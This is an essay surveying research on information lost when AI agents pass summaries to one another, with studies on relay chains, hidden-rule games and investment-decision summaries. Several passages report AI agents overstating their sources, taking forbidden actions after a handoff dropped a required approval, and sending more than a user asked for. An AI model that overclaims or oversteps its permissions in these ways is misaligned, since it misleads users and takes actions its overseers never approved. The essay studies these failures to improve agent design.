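# Giving downstream AI agents the original sources instead of upstream summaries

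## What one agent passes to the next, and what it costs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step, often for dozens of rounds. In each round, the model works only from its context, which is the text the software gives it for that output. Context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a short novel. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

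Long jobs outgrow a single context, and developers also split jobs among several agents, such as a planner, a researcher and a writer. Both situations require a handoff, in which findings pass from one context to another. The downstream agent relies on what the upstream agent passes on from its reading. Both can be the same model, continuing its own work after the software has cut older text. Often the downstream agent never sees the original source, meaning the document, tool output or log before any model reworded it.

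Suppose a report finds that a drug "reduced symptoms in one small trial of adults under 50". One agent reads the report and tells the next that the drug reduced symptoms in one small trial of adults. The second agent, compiling a longer overview, shortens this to "the drug reduced symptoms in a trial of adults". A third agent, which has to suggest treatments, reads the overview and recommends the drug to everyone. Neither summary is false. The overview didn't justify recommending the drug to everyone, but the third agent also couldn't have learned from it that the trial included no one aged 50 or over.

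The example is invented, but its first step is common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific abstracts and articles behind them. They looked for three kinds of broadening: a finding about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general, "reduced" becomes "reduces", or a description becomes a recommendation. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in expert-written summaries of the same articles. In summaries of abstracts, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request to summarise. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and summaries by the Claude models among them did not differ significantly in breadth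 from the abstracts.

Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the main conclusions of seven research systems, including GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, against the documents those systems cited. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of the claims were materially stronger than the documents warranted. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%. The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, because a model did the scoring and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its "material" verdicts. One recurring error was reporting a result from a particular setup without its limits, like the missing age limit in the drug example.

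### What happens along a chain

One careless summary is a small problem if someone downstream can repair it. In several experiments, researchers have passed a text through many models in a row to see what comes out at the end.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for being hit by a rock, so the number was almost the only detail left intact. On news articles, the same model lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Repeated rephrasing within English also degraded the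 texts. Tighter prompts helped, as did a setting that makes the model's word choice nearly deterministic. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Summarising is closer to what agents do at a handoff. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) presents TransTrace, a dataset of 700 chains in which people or models summarised a paragraph in 50 to 60 words, each working only from the previous summary. After five steps, human chains scored 0.46 and the five models between 0.66 and 0.82 on an estimate of how far the final summary still followed logically from the original. (The paper's conclusion states that model-only chains drift most, but its results table contradicts this.) Chains that mixed people and models scored about 0.8, but they had only two steps and so fewer chances to go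 wrong.

The more lasting contribution of that paper is a piece of information theory that it borrows. Let $S$ be the original text and $S_n$ the version after $n$ rewrites, each made only from the version before. Then

$$I(S; S_n) \le I(S; S_{n-1}),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality permits a rewrite that loses nothing. It rules out a rewrite that gains. A model asked to restore missing detail might guess that a small trial had an age limit, but it cannot learn that the limit was 50 from a text in which the number no longer appears. The way out is to break the assumption and let some later agent read $S$ again.

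In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 relays, with an instruction to share "the important parts" each time, and repeated the whole chain 100 times. On average, about nine of 26 marked details survived, and the place name always did. Hedged statements had a half-life of one step, so a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" tended to vanish or lose its qualification almost immediately. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader raised the average only from 8.7 details to 8.8. In another experiment, extremely confident texts became more moderate and heavily hedged ones became more assertive, so relaying does not always inflate confidence, but a claim that deserved its hedges can still end up overstated. People who read relayed versions of those texts found them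 more credible than the originals. The news-article experiment used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and its instruction encouraged cutting.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) suggests that much of the loss comes from the invitation to shorten. Each model received a brief containing twelve facts and had to reissue it in full. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six handoffs in every message format tested. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the figure fell to between 61% and 82%. The damage therefore comes from condensing the text or giving the job to a weak model, rather than from passing text along in itself. Zeng also replaced one name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains, and the wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. A careful relay would pass on "a trial of adults"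 just as reliably as the full sentence.

### Four things an agent can pass on

Designers of agent systems choose, in effect, among a summary, a quotation, a pointer and the full record, and they often combine them.

A summary is a shorter text in a model's own words. It can drop a fact, as with the age limit, or keep the fact but make it seem less important. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set up office tasks in which a reviewing agent correctly found a reason to stop, such as that nobody had approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff might still mention the approval but call it a formality, and the next agent would then ask to send the document. After several steps of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the requirement as binding. The equivalent for the drug would be "although the trial was small, the results are promising",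 which mentions the trial's size but no longer treats it as a reason to stop.

A quotation copies a passage word for word, so it would keep "adults under 50" intact, but it omits the surrounding text. If the report's next paragraph explained that half the patients had dropped out, the quoted sentence would be accurate but misleading. Someone also has to choose the passage, usually before anyone knows what the downstream agent will need. One simple rule is to keep whatever came last. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares this kind of handoff, which keeps the end of the earlier history in its original wording, with prose summaries, structured notes and the complete history.

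A pointer is a file path, web address or passage number that an agent can use to open the source when it needs to. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system of agents for engineering simulations, works partly this way. Its first handoff is a folder containing a short task description and the figures and data files that the description refers to by path, but not the message log of the agent that prepared it. A pointer loses no information as long as the file stays in place, but the downstream agent may never open it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters. These agents had found the addresses themselves, so the count doesn't directly test pointers handed over by another agent, but it gives little reason to assume that an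 available source has been read.

The full record is the log of everything an agent saw and did, including commands and their outputs. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies one common version, in which the upstream interaction is stored verbatim in shared memory for later agents to retrieve. This avoids errors introduced by rewording. But the record holds only what the upstream agent opened, which may be just a snippet of a source. Even with the full text in context, an agent may not use it well. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the complete documents they had cited, overstatement fell only a little. Instructions to match each claim to its evidence also did little for Luna on their own, and somewhat more for Sonnet 5. Combining the documents and instructions cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

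### Where the original can come back in

Re-grounding means basing a summary, a judgement or an action on the original source again. It can happen when an agent writes the handoff, when another reads it, or in a separate check.

If the writer goes back to the source, the second agent in the drug example writes its line from the report instead of the first agent's summary. It may still leave out the age limit, but not because the first agent did. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in its experiments to summaries of summaries, and finds that writing each summary from the record removes that loss. The upstream agent doesn't have to be the one who writes the summary. In one setup in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), the model taking over a coding job reads the whole record and writes its own summary before it continues.

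If the reader does it, the third agent opens the report before recommending anything. Sun and colleagues come close to measuring the benefit. They replayed 64 handoffs, most of which had lost the stop condition, with the full original description added back: the order to stop, the missing approval, who could grant it and what to do meanwhile. Recognition of the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. This is a best case, because the researchers picked the right text and inserted it, while an agent working alone would first have to suspect that something was missing. A plain prompt to check authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it didn't repair the handoff for any other agent that might rely on it.

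A checker is a separate agent or person that compares the handoff with the source. In the scoring method of Singha Roy and colleagues, for example, one agent searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each claim, another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it, and a judge then weighs the claim against both sets of evidence. A checker can limit itself to claims whose correction would change the decision, such as "under 50" when the patient is seventy.

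### The arithmetic

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends the whole context again every time. If five agents make 20 calls each with a 100,000-token source in context, they read 10 million tokens of it over the 100 calls. Replacing the source with a 1,000-token summary reduces the total to 100,000. Adding two quoted passages of 1,500 tokens each to the summary makes 4,000 tokens per call, or 400,000 in total. This costs four times as much as the summary alone and 4% as much as the full source.

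The same sums work for the other designs, provided they include the reading that somebody does beforehand to write or check the summary.

| What the agents receive | Tokens the five agents read | Tokens read to prepare or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Full source in every call | 10,000,000 | none |
| One summary | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Summary and two quoted passages | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Summary and pointer; each agent opens the source for one call | 600,000 | 100,000 |
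| Summary and pointer; one agent keeps the source open for all its calls | 2,100,000 | 100,000 |
| A new summary for each agent, written from the source | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| One summary, checked once against the source | 100,000 | about 200,000 |

Having each agent read the source once uses far fewer tokens than keeping it in context throughout. Passing a pointer also uses few tokens, unless an agent opens a long file and keeps it in context. Token counts don't translate directly into bills, since many providers charge less for text a model has just processed. A handoff with too little material can also increase token use later. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* cites earlier work which found that handoff material reduces the work left to the successor in coding tasks.

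Long contexts cost more money and take time to process, and irrelevant material in them can make answers worse. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five kinds of message between agents. In a four-agent pipeline, forwarding each agent's entire output used the most tokens at every model size and scored clearly below the best alternatives. Passing on only the conclusion worked fairly well in that pipeline but badly in a second setting, where two agents each held half the evidence and needed to see what the other had found. However, the long messages in this study were the agents' own reasoning rather than long original documents, and the models were fairly small.

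Singha Roy and colleagues offer a more direct comparison for documents. They had Luna revise its reports with either all the cited documents in context, 117,000 tokens on average, or the evidence their checker had extracted, mostly quotations with short notes, at 11,000. Scores against expert-written criteria rose by 4.1 points with the documents and by 4.4 with the extracts. Finding the extracts took many tokens, though. Luna's reports contained about seven main claims each. If both searching agents read every cited document afresh for every claim, as the method's description implies, the search takes about 1.6 million tokens per report, or about 234,000 per claim.

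## Agents learning hidden rules: notes written from notes or from the full record

Summaries of real documents are hard to grade because someone must first decide which facts mattered. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu avoids this problem by using 56 small interactive worlds whose rules are hidden from the players. Each attempt at a world, called a life, earns 0 to 5 marks depending on how far the player gets, with 5 for reaching the goal. Eight lives make a sequence. In the basic setup, a new agent plays each life and inherits only a note of at most 300 characters (two or three sentences) from the agent before it.

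In an invented example of a machine world, the screen shows a boiler with a tap, a valve, a heater and a whistle, beside a panel of lamps, three of them lit. The player isn't told that the aim is to blow the whistle. The boiler needs exactly one litre of water for each lit lamp, and the player must close the valve before switching on the heater. Heating the wrong amount of water cracks the boiler and ends the life. In the next life the rules are the same, but five lamps are lit and the boiler starts half full, so a list of the moves that worked last time is no use. Liu's worlds also change from life to life, so an agent has to pass on the rules rather than its moves.

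The rules of the invented world would fit in 300 characters with room to spare, and so would the real rules. Liu checked this by giving players a note written by the designer. The weakest of six models averaged 4.61 marks with that note, while the strongest averaged 2.21 with no information. The length limit alone therefore can't explain why a chain of agents does badly.

Knowing the rules also lets Liu grade a note fact by fact. A separate model reads the note and, for each question on a list about the world, picks an answer or "the note does not say". Each fact therefore counts as right, wrong or absent. Two grading models agreed on 91% of 1,591 such judgements. Since every life ends with a note, Liu can follow a fact along a chain and see when it first appears, whether the next writer keeps it and whether a later writer corrects a mistake.

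### What the writer reads and what the next player gets

Liu compared six conditions, which differ in who has seen what.

| Condition | What the writer of the note has read | What the next player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | there is no note | nothing |
| Oracle | the designer's list of rules | all the rules, in 300 characters |
| Relay | the inherited note and one life | a new 300-character note |
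| Compaction relay | the full record of every life so far | a new 300-character note |
| Record relay | there is no note | the full record of every earlier life |
| Memory | there is no note | everything, because the same agent plays all eight lives |

Relay is close to what working systems do. Replacing an agent's older history with a summary when its context fills up is usually called "compaction". According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), existing agents build each new summary on the last one, because starting from the full history every turn would be expensive. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the same arrangement in OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, where the summarising model receives its previous summary plus whatever has happened since.

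The four conditions with a sequence of lives use the same puzzles in the same order, so no sequence is easier than another. Liu averages the scores over lives five to eight, after the agents have had time to learn.

### Every model loses something

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Loss (Memory minus Relay) | Loss as share of what Memory learned | Memory life that the eighth Relay life equals |
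|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 39% | 3.0 |

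(DeepSeek's model played 31 of the 56 worlds. In the GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as the everyday model and Luna as the cheapest.)

The loss is positive for all six models, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. For four of them, a chain of eight agents ended up doing about as well as a single agent with its whole history had done after four lives. The chains learned more slowly, but they were still improving at the eighth life. Agents that inherited a note (Relay) also did far better than agents that inherited nothing (Solo), by at least 0.6 marks for every model.

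The weaker models lost less from the handoff than from failing to work out the rules. The handoff lowered the gpt-6-luna agents' score by 0.26 marks, but even with their full history they scored about 2.5 marks less than when they were given the rules.

A benchmark that counted only finished games would have missed much of this. The four weaker models reached the goal in 4% to 17% of late lives under Relay and in 10% to 27% under Memory, too few for a clear comparison. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) similarly reports that shortening an agent's context can leave its completion rate statistically unchanged while the agent takes many more steps to retrieve what it lost. The extra steps did not appear in the second environment tested, so shortening doesn't always cause them.

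People seem to do better at this. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had chains of people play simple video games and leave written messages for their successors. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. This isn't a fair comparison, though. Each person had two lives before writing, and Liu points out that many of the 56 worlds take more than one life to work out and that a successor never meets quite the same situation. Nobody has yet tested people in these worlds, although the graphical interface would allow it.

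### Splitting the loss into three parts

Two of the six conditions exist to find out where the loss comes from. Write $R$, $C$, $F$ and $M$ for the average marks under Relay, Compaction relay, Record relay and Memory. The loss then divides exactly:

$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R)$$

Each bracket compares two conditions that differ in one respect. Memory and Record relay provide the same evidence, but in Record relay a new agent reads it, so $M-F$ is the loss from changing the agent. The player in Compaction relay gets 300 characters instead of the record, so $F-C$ is the loss from compressing once. The player in Relay also gets 300 characters, but the writer has only an old note and one life to work from, so $C-R$ is the loss from compressing repeatedly.

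Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most. For gpt-6.1-sol the averages were $R=1.65$, $C=3.47$, $F=4.29$ and $M=4.24$, which gives

$$\begin{aligned}4.24-1.65&=(4.24-4.29)+(4.29-3.47)+(3.47-1.65)\\2.59&=-0.05+0.82+1.82\end{aligned}$$

Changing the agent did not measurably lower the score. Fitting the evidence into 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss.

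| Model, on its ten highest-loss worlds | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss | Share recovered when the writer reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

The 82% for gpt-6-astra is slightly inflated because new agents reading the record outscored the agent whose experience it recorded. This makes the first part of the total negative, which shrinks the total against which Liu measures the recovery. Measured from Record relay down to Relay, repeated compression accounts for 1.08 of 1.80 marks, or 60%. The same calculation gives 69% for gpt-6.1-sol and 47% for gpt-5.6-terra. With Terra, a single compression did at least as much damage as all the recompressing, since a weaker model writes a weaker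 note even from the whole record.

Liu doesn't settle why a new agent would beat the Memory agent, and the interval only just excludes zero. The Memory agent may do worse because it also keeps everything it said, including its wrong guesses. Something similar happened in *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, where replaying an agent's entire history scored 5.27 points below keeping a long but limited stretch of it. With the entire history, agents reused rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers in later calculations.

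The choice of worlds matters more. Liu picked worlds where the gap between Memory and Relay was large, and with only three chains per world, some of that gap will be bad luck in the Relay runs. New chains would probably have scored somewhat better in those worlds whatever the writer had read. Liu also ran Compaction relay on all 56 worlds with gpt-6.1-sol, which avoids this problem. Marks rose from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%. The uncertainty on that gain is wide (0.15 to 0.64 marks), but 61% is a safer estimate than 70%. On 29 worlds, gpt-6-astra recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

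In the full set, the benefit is also concentrated in a few worlds. If both averages include the same runs, gpt-6.1-sol's ten worst worlds account for nearly three-quarters of its total loss, and giving the writer the full record gained only about 0.08 marks per world in the other 46.

### Longer notes and better instructions

A designer who can't supply the full record might allow a longer note or ask for a better one. Liu tried both on the same high-loss worlds.

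Longer notes helped up to 1,500 characters. Ordinary Relay notes by gpt-6.1-sol led to 1.65 marks at 300 characters, 2.48 at 600, 3.83 at 1,500 and 3.65 at 3,000. A 300-character note written from the record led to 3.47, so access to the record helped nearly as much as making the note five times longer. For gpt-6-astra and gpt-5.6-terra, the 300-character note written from the record did slightly better than the 1,500-character ordinary note (4.18 against 3.97, and 2.37 against 2.31). Giving gpt-6.1-sol both the record and 1,500 characters added nothing. Liu interprets this to mean that a longer note partly replaces the record, because it has room for observations as well as conclusions.

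Changing the instructions for writing notes had very little effect on the score. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note, as the human players had done, instead of writing a new one raised the score from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it slightly at 300 characters and from 2.48 to 1.95 at 600. At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain lowered the score from 3.83 to 3.49. Differences of a few tenths mean little with only ten worlds, but none of these requests raised the score by close to the 1.82 marks that the full record added.

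### Why the writer needs the record when the reader doesn't

What the writer reads matters a lot, even though the next player gets 300 characters in any case. In the boiler example, three lamps are lit in the first life, the player happens to add three litres, and the whistle blows. It writes "three litres, then heat", which is true and looks complete. In the second life five lamps are lit, the player adds three litres, and the boiler cracks. The second writer now knows that three litres worked once and failed once. It can see five lamps on its own panel, but the first writer left lamps out of its note because it had no reason to think their number mattered. A writer with both records can see that three litres worked with three lamps and failed with five, and can guess the rule, which takes fewer words to state than either game takes to describe.

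Let $h_g$ be the record of life $g$, $n_g$ the note written after it, and $W$ the act of writing. Relay computes $n_g=W(n_{g-1},h_g)$, while Compaction relay computes $n_g=W(h_1,\dots,h_g)$. A Relay chain takes in new evidence at every step, unlike a chain in which models only rephrase the same text, but it can't compare the raw evidence of two different lives.

The graded notes fit this account. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of facts that a Relay note stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to about 50% by the fifth, then stopped rising. On a group of mostly high-loss worlds, gpt-6.1-sol's late notes stated 24% of the facts correctly under Relay and 47% when the writer had the full record. For gpt-6-astra, the figures were 40% and 54%.

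Chains of notes forget more than Liu suggests in describing them as good at carrying a conclusion and poor at reaching one. A correct fact in one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes survived into the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact turned up in the next note 14% of the time. If $p$ is the share of facts in the note, each handoff drops about $0.11p$ and adds about $0.14(1-p)$, which balance at $p=0.56$. This is close to the 50% at which the notes levelled off, given that some of the facts that turn up are wrong. At 89% per handoff, only about 44% of the facts in a first note would survive seven handoffs unless a later agent rediscovered them. With the full record, a writer can find a rule that no single life reveals and restore one that an earlier note left out.

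Repeated compression should therefore do no harm where one life is enough to understand a world, and it did almost none. In the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol with full memory solved within two lives, the loss was 0.03 marks, compared with 0.62 in the 20 it solved in the third or fourth life and 1.01 in the remaining 23. The loss was largest in machine worlds, at 2.23 marks. The weaker models lost little in machine worlds because they learned little there. They lost most in tool, care and trade worlds that the stronger models found easy. At least over the range of models that Liu tested, the problem persists in better models but shifts to harder worlds.

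### Beyond the small worlds

Liu does not claim that losses this large occur in real work. The worlds are small and synthetic, and the agents had to discover the rules. An agent summarising a contract can see the terms, so its task is more like a world it can solve in one life. In Zeng's experiment, a strong model asked to reissue twelve stated facts in full kept nearly all of them.

Even an agent that is given the answers can write notes that make it perform worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without help, in which the model wrote lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but it solved only 52.6% after going through the set ten times and updating the lessons after each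 puzzle. A failure to discover the solutions can't explain this drop, because the model had the correct ones at every step. It did still have to turn them into general lessons, which is different from copying out a fact.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. When the model rewrote its lessons at every step, its accuracy on their puzzle stream was 43.2%. Forbidding it to edit old lessons, while leaving them in view, raised accuracy to 50.0%. Hiding the old lessons as well, so that each new one came only from fresh solutions, raised it to 70.0%, and keeping the raw solutions with no lessons gave 76.6%. In this sequence, hiding the old lessons made a larger difference than forbidding edits, although Zhang and colleagues identify rewriting in place as the most damaging step. The results agree with those from Liu's worlds, even though the puzzles and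 the kind of note are different.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from software. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, repeatedly compacted the histories of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks and found changes between −3.7 and +5.6 points. This was a mild test of repeated compaction on the main coding benchmark, where the typical run needed no more than two compactions even at the tightest limit. In a much harsher version, the agent rewrote its summary after every action. On the same benchmark, Opus scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while Sol scored 82.4% and 84.4%.

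Those results don't contradict Liu's, because the agents could go back to their sources. Each fresh context contained the original task, and the agent could reopen the program's files on disk. In the hidden-rules games, a successor can't revisit an earlier life unless someone kept the record, and can at best repeat the experiment. *When the harness decides success* (2026) builds its tests around the same two differences: whether a fact is shown or has to be derived from clues, and whether a lookup can recover it. A boiler rule that takes two lives to see has to be derived, and a lookup can't recover it. Belcak and colleagues found only one benchmark on which every compacted run scored below the full history, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Its questions also require the agent to combine separate pieces of evidence, in this case from several Wikipedia articles, although the agent can reopen them.

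A large enough note may also make the record unnecessary. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated robot and rewrite its notes after each attempt using only the previous notes and that attempt, as in Relay. On four precise tasks, such as inserting a peg, it succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts. An agent that kept its whole history in one conversation succeeded in 18 and used more than twice as many tokens. The notes could be up to 32 kilobytes, about a hundred times Liu's limit, and they included commands and outcomes from earlier attempts as evidence. The result agrees with Liu's finding about longer notes. Yao and colleagues didn't test notes written from the full record, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

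### What rewriting from the record costs

Liu advises builders to keep the raw record outside the working context and give it to whoever writes the next summary, or to allow a longer summary where that is impossible. Liu adds that keeping the record takes up storage rather than context. That is true for the player, but the writer still has to read the record. Over seven handoffs between eight lives of equal length, Relay writers read seven lives in all, while Compaction relay writers read $1+2+\dots+7=28$. The total grows with the square of the number of handoffs. Record relay, which passes the record to the players, makes the model process much more text because the record is in context at every move. If a life takes 30 moves, the model processes $28\times30=840$ lives' worth of old record.

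Belcak and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which the software stores every message and the agent searches the store when it needs something, such as the result of one coin toss out of many. Searching works when the agent knows what to look for. But the second boiler player could search the first life for "water" and never think to look for the lamps, so a writer that reads everything may have an advantage over a search tool in finding rules nobody has guessed yet.

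Giving the player the record as well is a separate choice. In Liu's high-loss worlds, players with the full record beat players with 300 characters for all three models. But in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), agents given a compact account of an earlier, related task, written for the task at hand, succeeded more often than agents given the full log and used 48.9% fewer tokens. An old log contains values that no longer apply, and the agent has to sort them out while it works. Both results are compatible with storing the record and letting a writer read it, though the writer in *Beyond Retrieval* also had the advantage of knowing what the next agent had to do.

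A model writing from the full record can still add things that aren't in it. Min and Chen checked whether the decisions and next steps in OpenClaw's summaries had any source in what the agent's tools had returned or in the previous summary. A judging model found no source for up to 55% of those in the first summary of a run, which was written directly from the history. The share across all summaries was 39%, but later summaries had an easier test because an entry could pass by repeating the previous summary. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed sending the film list as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found.

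## Company reports summarised before an investment decision

An agent that summarises a company report can see all the facts, unlike the players in Liu's games, but must leave most of them out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee et al., 2026) measures how these omissions affect an investment decision when the model making it sees only the summary.

The researchers used 300 "management's discussion and analysis" sections from quarterly filings and the question-and-answer parts of 297 earnings calls, all from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms. In the filing section, managers explain the company's results, its cash position and the trends and uncertainties they know about. According to the guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations*, the section is intended to give managers flexibility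 in how they do this. On an earnings call, managers answer analysts' questions about the quarter. Both kinds of text often explain why a number changed or whether the change will last.

A summarising model cut each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A decision model then read either the document or the summary and estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would return less than −5% (bearish), more than 5% (bullish) or something in between (neutral) over the next quarter. It had to rely on the text alone and ignore the share price and anything else it knew about the company. Lee and colleagues used two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, both among their makers' cheaper models.

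### Two measures of a changed decision

The decision is whichever of the three labels has the highest probability. It flips if the summary leads to a different label from the full document, and the decision flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the label changed. If $p$ holds the three probabilities from the document and $q$ the three from the summary, then

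$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{k}|p_k-q_k|,$$

which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two invented companies show why both measures are useful.

| Company and text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full document | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | neutral |
| A, summary | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 | bullish |
| B, full document | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | bullish |
| B, summary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | bullish |

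For company A, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.02+0.04+0.06)=0.06$, and the decision flips. For company B, it is $\tfrac12(0.15+0.05+0.20)=0.20$, more than three times as large, but the decision stays the same. The flip rate for the pair is 50%.

The decision on Company A was close from the start, and a model can decide a close case differently from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues therefore had each decision model read the same full document again. The decision changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. Even a summary that lost nothing would probably flip about that many decisions, so the other flip rates should be compared with these rates rather than with zero.

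### How often the summaries changed the decision

The rates below are averages over the two decision models.

| What the decision model read | Filings flipped | Calls flipped | Reading needed to prepare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% | none |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | the source once |
| Two models' plain summaries, merged by a third step | 25.6% | 21.7% | the source twice, then the summaries |
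| A summary told to keep qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% | the source once |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | the source twice, then the summaries and some short passages |

A plain summary changed the decision for nearly a third of the filings. Two cruder programs, which shorten a text by deleting the words they rate as least informative, changed between 41% and 60% of decisions. Summarising a document in pieces changed about 30% of decisions for both kinds of source.

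Lee and colleagues tested plain summaries of 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents. Longer summaries brought the probabilities closer to those from the full document, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the floor.

The result also depended on which model wrote the summary. When four models summarised the same document, two summaries led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. The models had similar overall flip rates, so they made their mistakes on different documents. A downstream agent with one summary cannot tell whether another model's summary would have led it to a different decision.

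### Numbers without their explanations

To find out what had gone missing, Lee and colleagues had a model split filings into single facts and sort them into three kinds. A headline fact is a main signal, such as "revenue rose 12%". A context fact affects how to read a headline, for example "most of the increase came from one order that the customer brought forward". Boilerplate is background that affects neither, such as a description of the company's divisions. (These examples are invented.)

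Context made up 25% of the facts in the sources but 9% of those in the summaries. The drop was much larger for filings than for calls.

The instructions are partly to blame. The plain prompt required exactly 20 bullets, each with one fact or figure, and did not allow facts to be combined. The 12% rise and the early order would therefore need separate bullets, and the early order could be left out to make room for other headlines in the filing. A summary that kept only the rise would still be accurate, like the drug trial summary that omitted the age limit.

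The other prompt asked for about 250 words in bullets, with one "decision-relevant point" in each. It told the summarising model to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, to include caveats when they change the interpretation, and to preserve the direction and confidence of the source. It also told the model that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the bullets. This prompt cut the flip rate on filings by about ten percentage points, but the reduction may not all come from keeping qualifiers, because the prompt changed several things at once. For example, a model that has been told what the decision is can choose facts to suit it.

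Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by taking summaries that had flipped a decision and adding back context facts that the summariser had dropped. This reversed 37% of the flips. Adding boilerplate or randomly chosen facts instead reversed 16% to 19%, presumably because almost any extra text can change a close decision. The difference suggests that missing context accounts for roughly a fifth of the flips, although the restored facts may not have included everything that mattered.

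The comparison with boilerplate is also a little circular, because the model sorting the facts labelled a fact as context if it expected that removing it would change how the decision model read a headline, and as boilerplate if not. The randomly chosen facts are a fairer comparison, and context did better than those too. This is good evidence that the summaries dropped facts that mattered, but weaker evidence that qualifiers as such matter more than other important facts.

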